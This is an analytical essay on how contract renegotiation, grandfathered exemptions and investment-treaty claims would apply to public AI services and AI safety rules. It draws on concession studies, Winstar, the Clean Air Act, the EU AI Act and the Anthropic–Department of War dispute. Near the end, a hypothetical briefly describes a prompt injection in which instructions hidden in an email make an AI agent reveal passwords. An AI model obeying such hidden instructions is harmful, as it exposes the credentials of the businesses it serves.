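National figures vary widely, partly because some samples are small. Makovsek and colleagues list renegotiation rates of 22% for the United Kingdom (37 projects), 40% for American highways (20 projects) and 73% for French car parks (several hundred contracts). They cite a rate of zero for India, yet GI Hub's interviewees on Indian highways described a high risk of renegotiation. Either practice changed or the earlier count missed many renegotiations.

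Contract changes can be inexpensive. In a survey of 171 British projects, changes made in 2006 raised annual charges by 1.1%. Most cost £5,000 or less, and the public side requested nearly all of them. One exception was the rail link to the Channel Tunnel. The government renegotiated its failing concession in 1998, and the cost to taxpayers eventually reached an estimated £10.2 billion.

Renegotiation can be a sign of a good relationship. *Renegotiations and renewals of public contracts*, a study of French car parks, found that a moderate number of renegotiations made a city more likely to keep the same operator, as long as the city had discretion over the award. The two sides may have learned to work together, or the city may have come to depend on the operator. However, the Psaros Center (2026), a finance centre at Georgetown University, counts companies that renegotiated almost immediately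 after securing their financing among the failures of such partnerships.

### Bargaining without rivals

Several companies may compete for a concession, but after the award the government normally bargains with only one. That company knows its own costs better than the government does, and the government cannot let the water supply stop while it looks for a replacement. The World Bank notes that construction delays further strengthen the company's position, because politicians are under pressure to deliver what they promised. The company can use this position to demand better terms from the government, which is the reverse of the hold-up that investors fear from the state.

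Suppose a city uses an AI system to screen benefit claims and wants the supplier to add a step in which a person reviews every refusal. The change would cost the supplier $4 million. A rival would charge $5 million, but the city would first have to spend $12 million switching to the rival's system. The current supplier can therefore ask for almost $17 million. If the city could let the rival add the review step to the existing system, as Chile does with extra roadworks, the supplier could not ask for much more than $5 million.

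Companies that expect to renegotiate can also bid too low. A firm might offer to build a $100 million road for $80 million, win the auction, and recover the difference later. Guasch warns that the auction may then select the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the most efficient one.

In his data, outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts that governments awarded by competition but only 8% of those they negotiated directly with one company. He explains that a company negotiating alone can get generous terms at the start and has little reason to ask for more. But more than three-quarters of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of competition.

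Guasch also attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications to competition after the award. If an operator threatened to leave, the government could often turn to another company already providing the service.

### The role of regulators

Guasch found a renegotiation rate of 17% where a regulatory body existed and 61% where none did. A professional regulator can check whether an operator's costs have risen, and can reject a request that a minister might accept for political reasons.

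The difference could arise partly because countries had set up regulators mainly in sectors where renegotiation was already rare. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002) reduced this problem in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* by studying only transport and water, using 307 concessions in five countries. The parties had renegotiated 162 of them, and the economists focused on the 53 renegotiations that companies had started.

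In their model, a company that turns out to have high costs demands better terms, and succeeds if the state cannot enforce the original ones. They expected a regulator to make renegotiation less likely because it brings expertise in writing contracts and makes the government's refusal to renegotiate more believable. In the data, a regulator significantly reduced the probability of renegotiation, even after they controlled for sector, economic growth, elections and the quality of the bureaucracy.

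The result became less certain when they accounted for parties choosing contract terms with the risk of renegotiation in mind. They first predicted terms such as the contract's length from the country's institutions and the sector, then used the predictions in place of the actual terms. The regulator's effect lost statistical significance in three of the five versions. One explanation they offer is that regulators work mainly by choosing suitable terms at the start, rather than by resisting demands later. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, their companion paper on renegotiations started by governments, again found that having a regulator in place when awarding a concession was important.

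The regulators in these studies dealt mostly with prices and service. An AI safety institute would have the same effect only if it could also judge what a change to the software should cost. In the benefits example, if an expert could show that the review step cost $4 million, a demand for $17 million would be hard to defend, although the city would still have no other supplier. Most of the renegotiations concerned money, so the studies don't show whether regulators discouraged useful safety changes along with opportunistic ones.

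### France's green motorway package

One renegotiation in France concerned environmental standards. Older French motorways had weaker protection against noise and water pollution than new ones, and the state wanted to improve them after a national consultation on the environment. VINCI, which runs a large part of the network, says it proposed the programme. According to VINCI Autoroutes' *Rapport d'activité 2010*, the company agreed to invest €750 million over three years, and the state extended the company's concessions by one year. The works included measures to protect water, wildlife and people living nearby.

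Parliament had to pass a law in 2009 to allow the extension, because such works were normally funded by raising tolls. According to a later parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the whole programme came to €1 billion, and further toll increases were undesirable after the many since privatisation in 2006. Under the extension, drivers would still pay for the works, but decades later.

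Whether the price was fair is hard to tell. Suppose the extra year was 22 years away and would bring the company €3 billion after costs. When the parties signed, that year was worth about €550 million at a discount rate of 8%, in which case VINCI overpaid, but almost €1.3 billion at 4%, in which case the public overpaid. The answer also depends on what the works cost. In 2013 France's audit court recommended that the state obtain the actual costs from the companies and re-examine the financial models, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. An inquiry published by Vie publique, a government information site, found that the transport ministry did not negotiate with the motorway companies from a position of strength.

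The government used the same method again on a larger scale. It planned €3.6 billion of motorway works in return for three more years of concession, and signed an agreement with the companies in April 2015. Each extension also postpones the date when rivals can compete for the motorway. An agency that extended an AI contract to pay for a safety improvement would delay competition in the same way.

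### What carries over to public AI services

An AI service gives its supplier some of the bargaining power of a water company, but for different reasons.

| | Road or water concession | Public AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Usually 15 to 30 years | Often under 10 years, with possible renewals |
| What the state has at the end | The road or pipes | Often only its data, because the supplier keeps the model |
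| Data | Traffic counts, meter readings and maintenance records | Case files, staff corrections and test results, perhaps in the supplier's format |
| Staff | A new operator can usually hire the existing workers | Officials may have lost practice in doing the work themselves |
| Improvements | Construction over several years | Software updates within days or weeks, which often only the supplier can make |

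Shorter contracts help the government because rivals can bid more often, and it also helps if several companies offer similar models. An agency that can move its work to another model within a few weeks is closer to the position of the governments in Guasch's data that could turn to a second electricity company. The danger is greatest when a supplier has built a system around one agency's records and procedures. A new supplier may then have to connect its own system to dozens of databases and test it on the agency's cases before taking over, whereas a new road operator can start on the day the old one leaves.

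Control of the data therefore matters more than the contract's official length. An agency that holds complete records of past cases, including the errors its staff corrected, can ask rival suppliers to show how well their systems would have handled those cases. If the current supplier holds the records, the agency may not even be able to prove that its system is unsafe.

Software is much easier to update than infrastructure. Rules introduced after the 1999 fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel led the operators of the nearby Fréjus tunnel to build a parallel safety gallery almost 13 kilometres long. Work began in 2009. The gallery was later redesigned as a second tube for traffic and opened in July 2025, according to CETU (2025), the French government's tunnel research centre. An AI supplier might correct a dangerous fault for all its customers in a week, so it would have a weaker case for a large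 payment or a longer contract.

But a supplier that can improve a system quickly can also change it without anyone reopening the contract. Makovsek and colleagues call it "tacit renegotiation" when one side stops enforcing a provision and the terms change in practice. They note that more than 15% of the British projects in the survey had no full-time contract manager. An agency with nobody to test each new version of a model might not notice that an update had removed a safeguard it was paying for.

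England's health service is a public example of how dependence on a supplier can grow, although the case concerns data-analysis software more than AI models. The service began using Palantir's software in March 2020 for a nominal £1 and agreed a two-year contract for about £23 million that December. In 2023 it gave Palantir another contract, for about £25 million and without a competition, to keep services running during the move to a new platform. That November a group led by Palantir won the contract for the new platform, worth £330 million over up to seven years. Other companies could bid for the platform contract, so the award does not prove that the health service had to choose Palantir, but by then Palantir had more than three years' experience with the service's data.

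Leaving a technology contract can also be expensive. France hired a consortium, Écomouv', to build and run an electronic lorry tax system. The government suspended the tax in October 2013 after protests in Brittany and ended the contract a year later, according to the Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2017* (2017). The state owed nearly €1 billion in compensation for a system that never collected the tax. Écomouv' had built roadside equipment for a single customer, whereas an AI developer can usually sell its model elsewhere, so the developer should lose less if a government leaves early. Whether the government pays only for those losses or also for the supplier's expected profits depends on the contract and national law.

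## Protection under national law: government contracts and exemptions for existing systems

Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, so an American AI developer that serves American customers cannot use one to challenge a stricter safety law passed by Congress. It has to sue in American courts, relying on its government contracts and the Constitution.

The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but it gives a developer little protection against new rules. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a dispute about beachfront land, the Supreme Court remarked that people who own goods for sale should know that new regulation may make them worthless. The government would owe a developer money if officials carried away its chips, but probably not if Congress banned the sale of its model. A developer with a contractual promise from the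 government is in a much better position.

### *United States v. Winstar*

The leading American case on such promises, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), concerns savings banks, known as thrifts. In the early 1980s interest rates rose so high that many thrifts paid depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, about 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. In 1985 regulators estimated that closing all the insolvent thrifts would cost $15.8 billion, but the federal fund that insured their deposits had only $4.55 billion.

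The regulators instead persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. A buyer took on debts larger than the assets it acquired. In return, the regulators let it treat the difference as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", which counted towards the capital that every thrift had to hold against losses.

Suppose a thrift with assets of $200 million and debts of $190 million took over another with assets of $80 million and debts of $90 million. The merged thrift had assets and debts of $280 million each, so it had no real capital. With $10 million of goodwill on its books, it appeared to have capital of 3.4%, above the 3% minimum that applied from 1982. In the Winstar deal, the regulators let the buyer take up to 35 years to write off the goodwill.

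Capital requirements are safety rules for banks, so the regulators had in effect promised a long exemption from a safety rule. Congress withdrew the exemption in 1989 with a law that stopped thrifts from counting goodwill as capital, though some goodwill still counted during a short transition. Regulators then seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts in the case. The third survived by raising private capital.

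All three sued for breach of contract and won by seven votes to two. The Court accepted that Congress could change the rules and that the thrifts had to obey them. But the regulators had agreed to bear the risk of such a change, so the government owed damages.

The 35-year promise did not cause lock-in, because the unsafe accounting ended after a few years. It did not deter Congress either, although members expected the law to affect the government's contracts. But the circumstances were unusual. By one estimate, the crisis cost the public $140 billion through 1995, which made the risk of damages easier to accept. A legislature considering a rule to prevent an AI accident that has not yet happened would find that risk harder to justify.

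### The government's two defences

The government relied on two doctrines that make it harder to sue a state than a private company. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts do not read a contract as giving up a government's sovereign power unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, a government is not liable under a contract when its own public and general acts prevent it from performing. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the army. A federal railway agency then stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his arrived. He recovered nothing because the embargo applied to everyone.

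The justices in *Winstar* disagreed about why these defences failed. Four thought the unmistakability doctrine did not apply, because paying damages would leave Congress free to regulate. Justice Scalia and two others objected that almost every contract amounts to a promise to pay damages for not performing, so this reasoning would leave little of the doctrine. They applied the doctrine and found the regulators' promise unmistakable.

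Three justices considered the 1989 law not general enough for the sovereign acts doctrine to apply, because one of its substantial effects was to release the government from its own bad bargains. Justice O'Connor joined them in arguing more narrowly that even a general law would not have excused the government, since everyone could foresee changes in capital rules and the contracts dealt with that risk. Justice Scalia doubted that the doctrine added much to ordinary contract law, and the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* quotes him as saying it has "little if any independent legal force".

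A contract's protection against new laws depends heavily on what the government promised. In the later case of *Yankee Atomic Electric v. United States* (1997), a nuclear utility had bought enriched uranium from the government at an agreed price. Congress then charged utilities for cleaning up the enrichment plants. The utility argued that this raised the price after the sale, but a federal appeals court held that the government had never unmistakably promised not to impose such a charge.

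An AI supplier with a ten-year, fixed-price contract would probably be in the same position if Congress required independent safety tests. It would have a claim like the thrifts' only if the agency had promised, for example, that the supplier's internal tests would remain sufficient and that the government would pay if the law changed.

### What companies recovered

About 120 similar suits followed the thrift crisis, and some lasted more than twenty years. The awards varied enormously:

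- Glendale Federal, the survivor among the three thrifts in *Winstar*, won $909 million at trial in 1999. An appeals court rejected the calculation, and the bank eventually received about $381 million for losses it suffered by relying on the promise.
- California Federal claimed large lost profits but received only about $23 million, for the cost of raising replacement capital. The courts were not persuaded that the breach had caused the lost profits.
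- Anchor Savings won more than $380 million. It could identify a profitable mortgage business that it had sold because it needed capital.

An AI developer would probably have a stronger claim to recover money it spent relying on a promise than to recover expected profits, as under Germany's nuclear ruling.

*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is closer to a dispute about precaution. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for rights to explore for oil off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress barred approval of their plans for at least 13 months so that a scientific panel could study the environmental effects. The contracts listed the laws that would govern the project, including certain future regulations, but not this new statute. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken the contracts and had to return the $156 million, even though the companies might never have obtained the other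 permits they needed. If a government accepts a large payment for an AI licence and then suspends the licence for safety research, the contract's wording on future laws could similarly determine whether it must refund the payment.

### Termination for convenience

The thrift agreements were not ordinary purchases. When a federal agency buys goods or services, its contract normally contains a termination-for-convenience clause, which lets the agency end the contract whenever doing so is in the government's interest. The supplier then receives payment for completed work, its costs and a reasonable profit on unfinished work, and the expenses of winding up, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract.

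Suppose an agency buys an AI service for five years at $10 million a year, and the service costs the supplier $8 million a year to provide. After two years, researchers find a serious fault and the agency terminates the contract. The supplier has already spent $3 million preparing for the third year. If the termination were an ordinary breach of contract, the supplier could claim that $3 million plus the $6 million profit it expected over the last three years. Under the clause, it would receive about $3.3 million, assuming a 10% profit on the preparatory work, plus winding-up expenses.

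A court may read a termination-for-convenience clause into a contract that omits it. In *G. L. Christian v. United States* (1963), the army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and the contract lacked the clause. The court read it in because procurement regulations required it, and refused to award the expected profits. A supplier can still sue if officials terminate in bad faith, but bad faith is difficult to prove.

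The termination clause makes federal AI contracts much less restrictive than their official length implies. But terminating a contract also ends the service. Agencies usually buy AI as a commercial product, and the standard commercial terms require both sides to agree to any change, so an agency that wants to keep the service and add a safeguard must negotiate with the supplier.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

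A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, shows that a government can use its power as a buyer to remove safeguards as well as to demand them. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

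Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

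The administration's actions went much further than terminating a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

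Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August. She called the government's supporting record "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she also found "unlawful retaliation". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation before it. In its order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that, at that stage, Anthropic could still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could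 use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court does not appear to have decided yet. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

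The government held that the military, not a technology company, should have operational control. Anthropic regarded its restrictions as safeguards. The dispute reversed the usual roles, since the supplier wanted to keep the old terms for safety and the state wanted to change them. A rule that made every government contract easy to change would not always make AI safer.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how dependent a buyer can become. The department considered Claude a security risk but allowed up to 180 days to remove it.

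### Public contracts in France

French law gives a public authority more power to change a contract and usually makes it pay more for doing so. The principle goes back to a dispute about new technology. In 1874 the town of Déville-lès-Rouen gave a company the exclusive right to provide gas lighting. The town later wanted electric lamps, but the company refused to supply them, so the town hired another firm. In 1902 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled for the town because it had offered the work to the gas company first. In 1910 the same court held that the authorities could order a Marseille tram company to run more services, but the company could claim compensation for the extra burden.

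France's public procurement code now contains both parts of this rule. An authority can change a contract without the supplier's consent if the change preserves the contract's overall balance, and the supplier is entitled to compensation unless the contract provides otherwise. The authority can also end the contract in the public interest, but it normally has to pay the supplier for lost profits.

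If a safeguard would cost an AI supplier €2 million, a French hospital could order the supplier to add it and would pay the €2 million itself. An American federal agency with a commercial contract would need the supplier's agreement. If both buyers wanted to end their contracts instead, the American agency would normally pay less. The French rules therefore work better for a system that a small addition can make safe, and the American rules for one that the government needs to abandon.

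French suppliers have a weaker claim when the new requirement comes from a general law passed by parliament rather than from the authority that signed the contract. They usually receive some compensation only if the law seriously upsets the contract's finances.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Grandfathering also lets companies keep operating on old terms without a contract. The best evidence on how long such exemptions last comes from American power plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict federal emission standards for new plants but left most regulation of existing ones to the states. An old plant became subject to the stricter rules if its owner modified it in a way that increased pollution, though routine maintenance did not count.

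Many of the old plants were still running four decades later. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), generating units that had started by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil-fuel plants in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units. The exemption does not explain the whole difference, because many newer units burn natural gas, which contains little sulphur.

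*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, by Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz (2007), analyses the incentives that exemptions create for plant owners. An exempt plant has a cost advantage over any new one, so its owner has a reason to keep it running. The more work the owner can do on it without losing the exemption, the longer the advantage lasts. In 2003 the government tried to let owners replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's value at a time without triggering the stricter rules, which would have allowed them to replace most of a plant in stages and keep the exemption. A federal court struck down the change in 2006.

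Economists have tried to measure these effects:

- Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by roughly three years, but found no statistically significant effect on emissions.
- List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, used data from New York State. They found that the rules discouraged owners from modifying existing plants but had little effect on closures.
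- James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examined coal plants around the time when the government began enforcing the rules on modification more strictly. Plants that risked losing their exemption reduced their capital spending. The economists found no clear effect on emissions or on the plants' use of fuel and labour.

Together these studies support the idea that exemptions keep old equipment in use and discourage owners from improving it. The effect on pollution is less certain, perhaps partly because some of the discouraged investments would have let the plants run more and so pollute more.

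The threat of enforcement can also make owners more careful. In 1999, the government sued several utilities for modifying old plants illegally. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2009) found that, before the lawsuits, a one-standard-deviation increase in the probability of being sued was associated with a 10% fall in emissions.

Congress took twenty years to reach the old plants, and did so by another route. In 1990 it capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and required both old and new plants to hold a tradable permit for every ton they emitted. Unlike the thrifts, the plants had no contractual promise, so Congress could narrow their exemption without paying damages.

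### Chemicals already on the market in 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how an exemption can leave a regulator without the information it needs to end the exemption. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical so that the agency could review it. About 62,000 existing chemicals stayed on the market without a review. To order tests on an existing chemical, the agency first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, which was difficult without test results.

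The Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 existing chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed. The EPA had acted on fewer existing chemicals because it had reviewed far fewer of them, not necessarily because they were safer.

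Asbestos was the best-known failure. The agency banned most uses in 1989 after ten years of work, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome option. In 2016 Congress required the agency to review existing chemicals systematically, and in 2024 the agency banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

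An AI law that exempted existing systems from testing would create the same difficulty. If a regulator needed evidence of danger before it could test an old model, the developer would have little reason to look for any. A legislature could avoid this by exempting old systems from costly design requirements but still making their owners register them, report accidents and give testers access.

### Existing systems under the EU AI Act

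Article 111 of the EU's AI Act permanently exempts some existing AI systems and gives others more time to comply. A July 2026 amendment changed these terms and confirmed the later start of the high-risk rules. The current version is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Existing system or model | Cut-off date for first release | When it must comply |
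|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for private users | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 if covered by EU product law | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change |
| Part of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
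| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark its output as artificial |

Only high-risk systems for private users can stay exempt indefinitely. These include software that employers use to select staff or that banks use to assess borrowers. Exempt systems must still comply with the Act's bans and with other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

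The postponement also extended the exemption to more systems. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still gave the original cut-off date of 2 August 2026. The amendment ties the cut-off to the new start of the rules, so companies have up to another sixteen months to release systems that will be exempt, or two years for systems in regulated products.

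The exemption applies to a type of system rather than to each copy. According to the amendment's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, once a company has lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same type and model without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore release a hiring system to one customer in November 2027 and sell it to thousands more in the 2030s. This is broader than the Clean Air Act's exemption, which never covered new copies of an old power plant.

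The Act does not define a "significant change". The preamble to the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change counts as unplanned if the provider did not plan it in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. This test is hard to apply to exempt systems, because most of them will never have had such an assessment.

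### A hiring system that keeps changing

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Suppose a supplier first released that system in March 2027, before the cut-off, and the changes below all happen in 2028. The assessments apply CERRE's reasoning to this exempt system.

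| Change | Does the exemption end? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells the same version to fifty more employers | No | The type and design are the same |
| It retrains the system on the latest year's applications | Unclear | The data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist | Unclear | The risk may change although the code does not |
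| The supplier replaces the underlying language model, which significantly changes accuracy | Probably | The change affects a high-risk requirement, and no earlier assessment planned for it |
| The retailer adds video analysis and uses the system to choose staff for promotion | Very likely | The functions, data and purpose are all new |

If the exemption ends, the system needs a full conformity assessment. If it ends because the retailer modified the system, the retailer may have to arrange the assessment, because a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

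Frequent small updates are harder to classify. Suppose the supplier retrains the system every month, and each version ranks 2% of applicants differently from the one before. No single update looks significant, but after three years the system might treat a large share of applicants differently than the original did. If authorities compared each version only with its predecessor, the system could keep its exemption indefinitely, much as a power plant could have under the 20% rule. They could prevent this by comparing every version with the one in use on the cut-off date, provided the supplier had kept a copy.

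The exemption can also discourage a useful improvement. Suppose that with a newer language model, the system would wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants instead of 8%, and the supplier would earn an extra €200,000. If switching models ended the exemption and compliance cost €600,000, the supplier would lose €400,000 by improving its product. If every system had to comply, the supplier would owe the €600,000 either way and would make the switch. The coal plants that Bushnell and Wolfram studied faced a similar incentive when they reduced their capital spending.

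Competition should weaken this incentive for AI, since employers may refuse to pay for a system several years out of date. Many suppliers also rent their language model from another company, which may withdraw the old version and force a change. Long exemptions are more likely for systems that run on the supplier's or customer's own computers, use a model that nobody else can switch off, and do a job that customers rarely re-examine. A bank's credit-scoring system could fit that description, as could a tool that sorts applications for high-turnover jobs. People whom such a system wrongly rejects usually cannot compare it with a newer one.

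## How treaty claims against AI safety rules would work

No publicly known treaty claim challenges an AI safety rule. Lightfoot and colleagues listed 14 technology disputes up to early 2026, about matters such as taxi apps, internet domains and cryptocurrency, and none concerned AI safety. Nine were still pending. Among the others, IBM settled with Ecuador for $3.5 million, a telecoms company settled with El Salvador without payment, and Colombia defeated a claim over the ".co" internet domain. A spring 2026 note from the law firm White & Case, *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, still discusses AI claims as a matter for future tribunals. Some arbitrations are secret, so an unreported claim is possible.

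Suppose that businesses in a country use an AI agent to pay invoices and manage staff accounts. Researchers discover that a criminal can hide instructions in an email and make the agent reveal passwords, though nobody is known to have done so. The country's AI regulator suspends the agent until it passes a new safety evaluation, which takes nine months. Three foreign companies lose money:

- the data-centre owner, which built the facility in the country where the agent runs;
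- the contractor, which has a local office and a five-year contract to run the agent for the tax authority;
- the online seller, which sells subscriptions from servers abroad and has no staff or equipment in the country.

To win, each company would have to show that it has an investment in the country, that a treaty covers the investment, and that the suspension breached the treaty.

### Investments in the country's territory

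Most treaties define investment broadly. Germany's 2008 model treaty, for example, covers "every kind of asset". Some others, including Canada's treaty with Peru, limit the definition to a closed list of assets. Tribunals under the ICSID Convention usually also ask whether the company contributed money or other assets, took a risk, committed itself for some time and helped the country's economy.

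The data-centre owner meets these conditions easily. Quinn Emanuel argues that grid-connection rights, power contracts, permits and the loans that financed the building may also count as investments, so a foreign bank might have its own claim. But the owner's claim is difficult because the regulator suspended the agent and left the building alone. Methanex had a similar problem in its case against the United States, because it made only an ingredient of the banned additive. The tribunal required a legally significant connection between the ban and the investor, and found none. Under a treaty with similar wording, a data-centre owner that rents computing capacity to many AI companies would probably fail for the same reason.

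McLaughlin explains that tribunals look at the transaction as a whole when deciding whether there is an investment. An AI system that forms part of a wider business therefore normally shares its protection, and the contractor does not need to prove that the software alone is an investment. If the software had to qualify separately, it could do so as a copyright, patent or trade secret, depending on national law. It also matters little if the contractor does some of the work abroad. In *SGS v. Philippines* (2004), a Swiss inspection company provided most of its services outside the Philippines, but its liaison office there, which had several employees, gave it a sufficient connection to the country.

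The online seller is in the weakest position. In *Apotex v. United States* (2013), the tribunal treated a Canadian drug company as an exporter because it made its products in Canada, even though it had prepared them for American approval. The online seller could point to its local customers and revenue, which Lightfoot and colleagues think may help establish a connection. It could also claim that its user data is an investment, but two academic analyses reviewed by McLaughlin disagreed on whether data qualifies. *Einarsson v. Canada*, in which shareholders of a seabed-survey company object to the disclosure of its data, may provide an answer, but the case was pending when Lightfoot and colleagues compiled their list.

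An online seller has a stronger treaty claim if the country requires it to obtain a licence or install servers there. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, considers it arguable that the company has then made an investment in the country. Governments often impose these requirements to make foreign technology companies easier to supervise, but doing so may also give those companies a right to sue.

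### Which owners a treaty covers

Many leading AI developers would have no suitable treaty to invoke. The United States has no treaty with China, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan or India that offers investor-state arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*, a note by practitioners, suggests that the lack of such a treaty between the United States and China may explain why TikTok fought its American ban in national courts.

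Treaties cover Chinese developers in more of these countries, but some allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. China's treaty with the United Kingdom has this limit, so a Chinese contractor could not use the treaty's arbitration clause to complain that a British suspension was unfair.

The contractor might try to escape this limit by arguing that the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause entitles it to the wider arbitration rights that Britain gives investors from other countries. Tribunals disagree about whether this works. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?* reports that Sweden's Supreme Court held in June 2026 that such a clause can import arbitration rights from another treaty. The ruling matters outside Sweden because many investment arbitrations have their legal seat in Stockholm, where Swedish courts can review the awards.

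A company can also invest through a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, but not once the dispute is foreseeable, as Philip Morris found when it brought a claim against Australia. In the example, it would probably be too late once the researchers had published their discovery. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but Ireland has no bilateral investment treaty in force.

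McLaughlin points out that most treaties protect only investments a company has already made. A regulator that requires an evaluation before a foreign company enters the market therefore faces less risk of a treaty claim than one that suspends a service already in use.

### Whether the suspension breaches the treaty

Much of the writing on treaty claims over AI comes from law firms that represent investors or want to represent them. Their notes are good evidence of how a claimant would argue, but not of how a tribunal would decide.

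A claimant's simplest argument would be that it invested when the country had no special rules for AI. Eftekhar says a company could argue that a later "high-risk" classification imposed unplanned costs and so frustrated its legitimate expectations. McLaughlin thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed unless the government made a specific commitment. Lightfoot and colleagues also expect claims to fail where a technology has untested risks or needs further investigation before wider use. Even Quinn Emanuel, which writes for investors, accepts that an even-handed pause based on evidence and a fair procedure is different from a reversal aimed at one project.

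The companies would therefore do better to challenge how the regulator acted. If it suspended the foreign agent but not a domestic one with the same flaw, they could claim discrimination. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada had stopped exports of waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, citing environmental reasons. The tribunal found that the government had mainly wanted to protect Canadian waste companies from an American competitor, and ruled against Canada.

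Discrimination is harder to judge if local firms pay invoices with human staff and only foreign companies use AI. McLaughlin thinks a tribunal should compare companies that compete for the same customers, whatever technology they use. A safety rule for AI agents would then burden only the foreign companies. A tribunal that considered only the rule's effects, as the one in *Siemens v. Argentina* did, could find a breach. A tribunal that asked whether the state intended to favour local firms, as McLaughlin prefers, would not find a genuine safety rule discriminatory.

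The companies could also complain if the regulator gave no proper reasons, for example if it used another AI system to grade the evaluation and could not explain why the agent had failed. McLaughlin warns that unexplained automated decisions can breach fair and equitable treatment. Tribunals also consider the investor's conduct. In *Genin v. Estonia* (2001), a bank that lost its licence had refused to tell the regulator who ultimately owned its parent company, and the tribunal took this into account. By the same reasoning, a developer that withheld the agent's records would have a weaker claim. McLaughlin expects tribunals to have more sympathy for a developer that cannot explain an advanced model than for one that refuses to try.

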